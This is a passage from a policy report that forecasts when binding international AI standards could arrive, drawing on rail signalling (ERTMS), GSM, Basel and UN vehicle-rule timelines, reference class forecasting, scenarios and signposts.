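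Some of the delay in AI standards is not specific to AI. The newsletter adamleonsmith reports that the revision of the European cement standard has taken more than a decade, even though cement has changed less than AI.

One solution is to revise standards more often. Trout and colleagues explain that a standard has to change about as fast as the technology or stay so general that it gives auditors little help. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO probably revises about every five years, does not mention hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, prescribes specific safeguards against them and changes every quarter. Trout works for the company that maintains AIUC-1, so he has an interest in the comparison, although he and his colleagues acknowledge that companies may find AIUC-1 burdensome and hard to keep up with. A private company can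 also revise its own text quarterly much more easily than 30 governments can revise a law.

Another solution is for standards to specify results. Trout and colleagues compare checking whether a car has brakes with checking whether it stops within a set distance. The distance rule still works when manufacturers invent better brakes. An AI standard could likewise set the share of attacks that a model must withstand and leave the method to the developer. But such a standard needs a trustworthy test, so it depends on solving the measurement problem first. The test would also need regular updates, because researchers keep inventing new attacks.

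The claim that standards hold back innovation is weaker than the claim that they are slow. The Singapore Consensus argues that uncertainty about safety is delaying the adoption of AI, which fits the survey of business leaders. Fast-changing capabilities will make detailed AI standards harder to finish, but revisions should be cheaper than in rail, and it is not clear which effect is larger.

### Rivalry between states

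European governments disagreed about train control, but none feared that a neighbour would gain a military advantage by installing it first. The European Court of Auditors found that people across the rail industry generally accepted the idea of a single system, even where they did not want to pay for it.

AI developers and governments do fear falling behind. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company can slow its own work but not its competitors', so it could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Countries face the same problem. The paper cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thinks democracies can slow down only to the extent that they can keep their lead over China, and that stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

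Hostile states can still agree to inspections. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, although they were far more hostile to each other than any two EU members. AI inspections may be harder to agree on, because inspectors can count missiles but would have to test an AI model to judge it, and the access they needed could reveal how its developer built it.

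Scientists from rival countries can already work together. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus came from Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Singapore Consensus suggests that companies and governments might gain from sharing their definitions of unacceptable risk, even with competitors. It sets research priorities and is explicitly not a policy document, so it commits no government to anything.

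Governments outside the rivalry have gone further. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. The signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with technical standards that keep pace with the models, and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed, as did Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the American and Chinese governments did not.

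This group could make progress on its own, because three large American developers have joined it and want customers in its members' markets. It cannot bind a developer that stays out, and no majority vote could bring in Washington or Beijing, as one could have brought in a reluctant EU government in 1996. Rivalry will therefore probably delay a standard that covers every state with a frontier developer far more than one that covers only a willing group.

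### The causes compared

The table compares AI with train control for each cause and names the milestone that the cause affects most.

| Cause of delay | AI compared with rail | Milestone most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived equipment | Faster, except where AI is part of a long-lived machine | Wide adoption |
| Many companies that must act | Faster for frontier developers; unclear for companies that build on their models | Wide adoption |
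| Need for identical interfaces | Faster, except for AI agents that deal with one another | Binding date |
| Payers who do not benefit | Unclear: better incentives for everyday errors, probably worse for catastrophes | Wide adoption |
| Immature measurement | Slower | Agreed text |
| Changing specifications and capabilities | Unclear | Agreed text |
| Rivalry between states | Slower | Mandate |

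## A forecast for binding international AI standards, step by step

Some causes of the ERTMS delays should delay AI standards less, and others should delay them more, so the rail dates don't apply directly to AI. Forecasters often handle such problems by starting from how long similar past cases took. No published forecast appears to do this for AI standards using rail, so every forecast date or probability below that names no source is this report's own estimate.

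### How reference class forecasting works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member privately estimated how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

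Flyvbjerg (2006) retells this story in *From Nobel Prize to project management* to explain reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within that spread.

The method goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which named the "planning fallacy": planners think through the steps of their own project and overlook how many things can go wrong. If ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying a building, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

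Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive results, mostly for forecasts of construction costs. One of the studies found that the method outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Critics argue that complexity and honest error explain overruns better than optimism does.

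ERTMS is only one case, chosen for this report because it was slow. A forecaster who started from mobile telephones would expect AI standards much sooner. Collins, in *The outside view*, cites a study of private equity investments in which a broader set of past cases gave better forecasts than a few familiar analogies. However, the cases in a broader set resemble AI less closely. Flyvbjerg adds that comparable cases are hardest to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases cannot predict outcomes outside all precedent.

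### Other standards with known dates

In 1982 Europe's telephone administrations set up a group to design a common mobile phone system, GSM. In 1987, three years before the drafters published the first specifications, operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to launch it by 1991. Finland opened the first network on time, and more than 20 countries had one by the end of 1993. The operators built GSM beside their old networks and customers bought new phones, whereas the railways had to convert the networks they already had.

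Bank regulators took a different route and set common international rules without a treaty. In 1984 the United States asked the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the largest economies, to develop common rules for how much capital banks must hold. Talks moved slowly until American and British regulators agreed on their own version in January 1987. Foreign banks wanted access to New York and London, so other governments had a strong reason to join. The committee published its accord in July 1988, and members wrote it into their own laws by the end of 1992.

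Work on ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for the safety of cars' electronics, began in 2005 and ended in 2011. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. Drafting began in 2015, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the rule in June 2020, and it took effect seven months later. The United Nations (2020) counts 57 parties to it. Countries that apply the rule must accept one another's approvals, so it is a working example of mutual recognition, although neither the United States nor China has joined the agreement behind it. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and Driving Vision News reports that an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Governments could therefore start with a cautious rule and relax it as they gained experience.

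The rules for fully driverless vehicles are the closest parallel to a worldwide AI standard. The same UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the United States, China and the EU among their backers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the time needed to finalise the text at about ten years. Drafting took only the last two, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The earlier years went on groundwork while the technology matured. Early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

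The drafters also worked around the lack of an agreed pass mark. The new rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. An AI standard could do the same. But a safety case leaves more to the reviewer's judgement than a pass mark would, and a government that votes for a rule under this UN agreement may still decline to adopt it at home.

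The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected products. The European Commission asked for standards in February 2025, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to its *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Like EN 18286, it covers general principles and processes. More than 30 others are still in preparation, including the detailed ones for products such as routers and password managers.

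Governments can take many years to start drafting international rules. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, they agreed to start in November 2026, after 13 years of discussion (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be legally binding.

| Case | Mandate | Agreed text | Years to text | Binding date | Wide adoption |
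|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Cyber Resilience Act standard | 2025 | 2026 | 1.8 | Not yet | Not yet |
| EN 18286 (AI Act) | 2023 | 2026 | 3.2 | 2027, for the law it supports | Not yet |
| Basel capital accord | 1984 | 1988 | 4.3 | 1992 | 1992 |
| UN lane-keeping rule | 2015 | 2020 | 5 | 2021 | Not reached; the feature is optional |
| ISO 26262 | 2005 | 2011 | 6 | None; voluntary | No agreed measure |
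| GSM | 1982 | 1990 | 8 | 1991, by contract | 1993 |
| UN driverless rules | About 2016 | 2026 | 10 | Each country decides | Not yet |
| ERTMS | 1989 | 2000 | 10.3 | 2002 | 2030 at the earliest |
| UN autonomous weapons rules | 2026 | Due in 2028 | – | Undecided | – |

For the eight cases that have one, the median time from mandate to agreed text is 5.5 years. ERTMS was the slowest of the eight, so relying on rail alone would nearly double the forecast for this step.

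The table is also biased in the opposite direction. It includes only standards that people remember, and all but one of them produced a text. Some efforts fail, as the OSI networking standards did, but nobody keeps a list of abandoned standards that would show how often this happens.

### How late planned dates run

Kahneman and Tversky suggest a way to compare projects that have little in common, which is to forecast the overrun instead of the total. The overruns in the rail and AI records are easier to compare than their lengths:

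| Project | Planned | Actual | Actual ÷ planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg, ending its old train control system | 12 years | 14.5 years | 1.2 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 7 months | 9 months | 1.3 |
| EN 18286 | 23 months | 38 months | 1.6 |
| American positive train control | 7 years | 12 years | 1.7 |
| Danish signalling programme | 12 years | 24 years (forecast) | 2.0 |

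The middle figure is 1.6. Cantarelli and colleagues report average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power, so the rail and AI cases look fairly ordinary.

Multiplying official timetables by the ratio of 1.6 gives a quick check on them. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC wanted the delayed AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, about 14 months later. The ratio stretches that to 22 months, or August 2027. The Commission took three months to assess EN 18286. If the other standards take as long, their references would appear in the Official Journal in about November 2027, just before the high-risk rules apply. By the same calculation, the UN's experts would finish the weapons text in early 2030 instead of late 2028.

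### The arithmetic for one chain

On a generous reading, the Paris Declaration of November 2026 counts as the mandate for mutual recognition, although the governments that signed it did not promise to accept one another's certificates.

The forecast needs two more steps, writing the text and making it binding. The median of the eight drafting times is 5.5 years. Four cases have an ordinary legal date on which the finished text became binding. The wait for that date was 0.6 years for lane keeping, 1.4 for the AI Act, 2.7 for ERTMS and 4.4 for Basel, with a median of about 2.1. Adding the two medians gives 7.6 years.

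That total is too short. A better method is to add each of the eight drafting times to each of the four waits. This gives 32 possible totals, ranging from 2.4 to 14.7 years, with a median of about 8.2 years.

The median total time is longer than the sum of the steps' medians because a step can finish only a few years early but many years late. Suppose a standard needs two steps, and each is equally likely to take 2, 5 or 14 years. Each step has a median of 5 years, so the medians sum to 10. The nine possible totals are 4, 7, 7, 10, 16, 16, 19, 19 and 28 years, and their median is 16.

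Only one of the 32 pairs combines the fastest drafting with the shortest wait, for a total of 2.4 years. About a tenth of the pairs total 4 years or less, and about a tenth total 13 years or more.

Counting from November 2026, those figures give an early date of about 2031 for a binding mutual recognition rule, a middle date of 2035 and a late date of 2039. The forecast uses 2045 as the late date instead, because the eight cases include no failures and because testing AI is harder than testing most of what those standards cover.

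The pairing also assumes that slow drafting does not predict a slow change in the law. But the same disagreement between governments may delay both, which would make the true range even wider.

### The forecast

Each cell gives the three dates by which the milestone has about a 10%, 50%, and 90% chance of being reached. "Never" means the chance that the milestone is never reached is above 10%.

| Milestone | Binding within the EU, for high-risk systems | Mutual recognition | Binding on every state with a frontier developer |
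|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Reached in 2023 | Reached in 2026, on a generous reading | 2028 / 2035 / never |
| Agreed text | 2027 / 2028 / 2031, for the full set | 2029 / 2032 / 2040 | 2032 / 2041 / never |
| Binding date | 2027 / 2027 / 2029 | 2031 / 2035 / 2045 | 2035 / 2043 / never |
| First certified use | 2027 / 2027 / 2029 | 2031 / 2035 / 2045 | 2035 / 2043 / never |
| Wide adoption | 2030 / 2034 / never | 2033 / 2038 / never | 2036 / 2045 / never |
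| Retirement of the old systems | Not possible under present law | 2036 / 2045 / never | 2042 / 2055 / never |

The EU's binding date is already law, so the only risk to it in the forecast is another postponement, which has about a one in three chance. Wide adoption could still fail, because most providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess themselves and many will never buy a certificate. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the last milestone cannot be reached unless the EU changes the law.

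Standards for frontier models are further behind, even in the EU. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Instead, the Commission points developers to the code of practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. If the Commission made its request in 2028 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the first standard would gain legal effect in 2031.

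The forecast in the column for all states with a frontier developer depends mostly on when the United States and China ask for a common text. The weapons talks suggest that agreement could take a long time, and so does the chemical weapons ban. Negotiators began work on that ban in 1980, and it took effect in 1997. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) considers such agreements especially relevant because AI also has both civilian and military uses.

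The estimate gives equal chances to a mandate in 2028, 2031, 2035, 2045 or never. It takes three equally likely times from mandate to binding date, of 5, 8 and 12 years, from the 32 totals above. Of the 15 equally likely outcomes, one has a binding date by 2035, six have one by 2040, and three never have one. The median outcome is 2043.

### Published forecasts

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have estimated the chance that the United States and China will both sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed these figures in mid-2025:

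| By | Metaculus: any such treaty | This report: a binding technical standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 19% | Under 5% |
| 2035 | 30% | 7% |
| 2040 | 40% | 40% |

The two forecasts match in 2040 only by coincidence, since a short treaty of principles would satisfy the Metaculus question, while a binding standard also needs a detailed text. If the Metaculus forecasters are right about treaties, this report's 40% for 2040 is probably too high, because some treaties would never lead to a technical standard. On a stricter question, whether the two countries will agree on a treaty to limit artificial general intelligence before 2030, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance in mid-2026.

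In mid-2026, forecasters gave a 75% chance that a developer will release a frontier model in 2029 without third-party evaluation, according to Metaculus' *AI labs collaborate at least a little on safety in 2030*. They gave a 49% chance that a new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members will be created before 2029, and an 11% chance that every frontier developer will be working with at least one other on safety research at the start of 2030. The 75% figure is consistent with the forecast above, in which mutual recognition becomes binding in 2031 at the earliest.

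Foreign policy experts are more pessimistic about coordination. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked about 350 of them to rate from 0 to 100 how coherent AI governance would be in 2035. The median answer was 29, and more than 80% answered below 50. They thought a US-China agreement was the most likely way to get binding rules, but 54% also expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to build frontier models by 2035. If they are right, an agreement between two governments would no longer cover every frontier developer, and the timeline in the last column of the forecast would slip further.

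### Three ways it could happen

#### Ordinary consensus

This scenario assumes that no shock occurs and that committees write the texts, as they do now at CEN-CENELEC and the UN vehicle forum. ERTMS, ISO 26262 and the driverless rules support it, because they took between 6 and 10.3 years from mandate to agreed text when no one forced them to move faster. The forecast's middle dates, 2035 for mutual recognition and 2043 for a standard covering every state with a frontier developer, assume this scenario.

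One advantage of consensus over the faster routes is that most of those who must apply the text help write it. One weakness, clear from the rail record, is that committees tend to settle disagreements by leaving options in the text.

#### Law imposed on a few developers

Here a government, or a small group of them, acts without waiting for the rest. It requires the few companies that train frontier models to pass an outside audit against a common text, which experts write quickly. Drafting can be quick when participants comment but do not vote, as with the EU's code of practice, which took nine months.

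The Basel accord is the best support for the rest. Two governments controlled markets that foreign banks needed, so their private agreement became the international rule in under two years. The United States and the EU hold a similar position in AI. If both passed such a law by 2028, the laws could bind developers selling in those markets by 2031, the early date for mutual recognition.

The main counterevidence comes from American railroads. Congress required only a limited number of companies to install positive train control, and they still needed 12 years. Most of that delay should not recur with AI, because developers have no tracks to equip. China is a larger doubt. Chinese banks eventually wanted access to financial markets in New York and London, but a Chinese AI developer with customers at home and in countries outside the agreement could ignore a Western audit.

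#### Agreement after a serious accident

More than 70% of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' survey thought a serious AI accident would push governments towards more coherent rules. This scenario assumes an accident that kills many people or does great economic damage, and that investigators can trace to an AI system.

Accidents speed up the mandate much more than they speed up the later steps. After the Chatsworth collision, Congress passed its law in five weeks. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the Basel Committee agreed on new rules, Basel III, in 27 months, but it had existed for over 30 years and already had a text to revise. Phasing in the rules took until 2019, and later additions took longer.

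On that evidence, an accident in 2028 might produce a common text by 2031 that becomes binding around 2034. Without a draft ready, governments would probably require audits before anyone had agreed what auditors should check. A different accident could make agreement harder, for example if an AI system built in one country attacked another, which might then respond with export bans rather than a shared standard.

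### The pace of AI

Standards may not keep up with AI progress. The middle estimate is that a mutual recognition rule will take effect in 2035, but forecasters have recently struggled to predict AI's abilities 18 months ahead.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions about AI with results over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have a strong record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

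The forecasting errors were larger for mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. A year later, an expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

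Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. So people underestimated what models can do, but not how quickly the rest of society would change. Standards depend on governments and committees, which are among the slower-changing parts of society.

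Todd says many of his early 2025 forecasts underestimated AI progress because he placed them about halfway between the old average pace and the faster pace that began in 2024. Kahneman and Tversky recommend this kind of caution when a forecaster is unsure, but the faster pace held. This section's forecast, built on cases from 1982 to 2026, could fail the same way if AI changes how people write standards.

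AI could plausibly speed up drafting, which took up most of the time spent on the EU's AI standards. Models can already compare texts, find contradictions and write test software. If drafting times halved and everything else, including voting, passing laws and persuading rival governments, took as long as before, the median time from mandate to binding date would fall from about 8 years to 5.3, and mutual recognition would arrive in early 2032.

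Faster progress also makes accidents and public alarm more likely, which brings a mandate closer. But it raises the value of being ahead, which gives the leading countries a reason to refuse one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, only 5% of the experts expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

### Signs to watch

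The events in the table should move the forecast, by roughly the amounts shown.

| Event | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| The United States and China ask one body to draft a common text | The last column would run from that date: a mandate in 2028 puts the middle binding date at 2036 |
| The Commission requests standards for general-purpose models in 2027 | The first EU standard for frontier models would gain legal effect in about 2030, a year earlier |
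| The EU postpones its high-risk rules again | The EU binding date moves to 2029 or later, and the other columns slip by a year or two |
| Two institutes run the same test on the same model and get matching results | Mutual recognition moves two or three years earlier |
| Illinois or another state names a common text for its audits of frontier developers | An outside body could certify a frontier developer against it before 2030 |
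| The UN's experts deliver a binding text on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028 | The chance that the last column never happens falls from one in five to about one in ten |
| The United States and China both write the driverless rules into national law | A smaller change in the same direction |
| A third country produces a frontier developer | The last column slips, because another government must agree |
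| A serious accident that investigators trace to AI | A mandate becomes likely within a year, and the binding date moves to about six years after the accident |

Some of these events will attract little attention. Matching test results, for example, would do more for mutual recognition than another summit declaration.

The estimates should also change if nothing happens. If the United States and China have still not asked for a common text by the end of 2030, a 2028 mandate is ruled out. Spreading its probability equally over the remaining possibilities moves the median binding date for the last column from 2043 to about 2048, and raises the chance that a binding standard never arrives from one in five to one in four.
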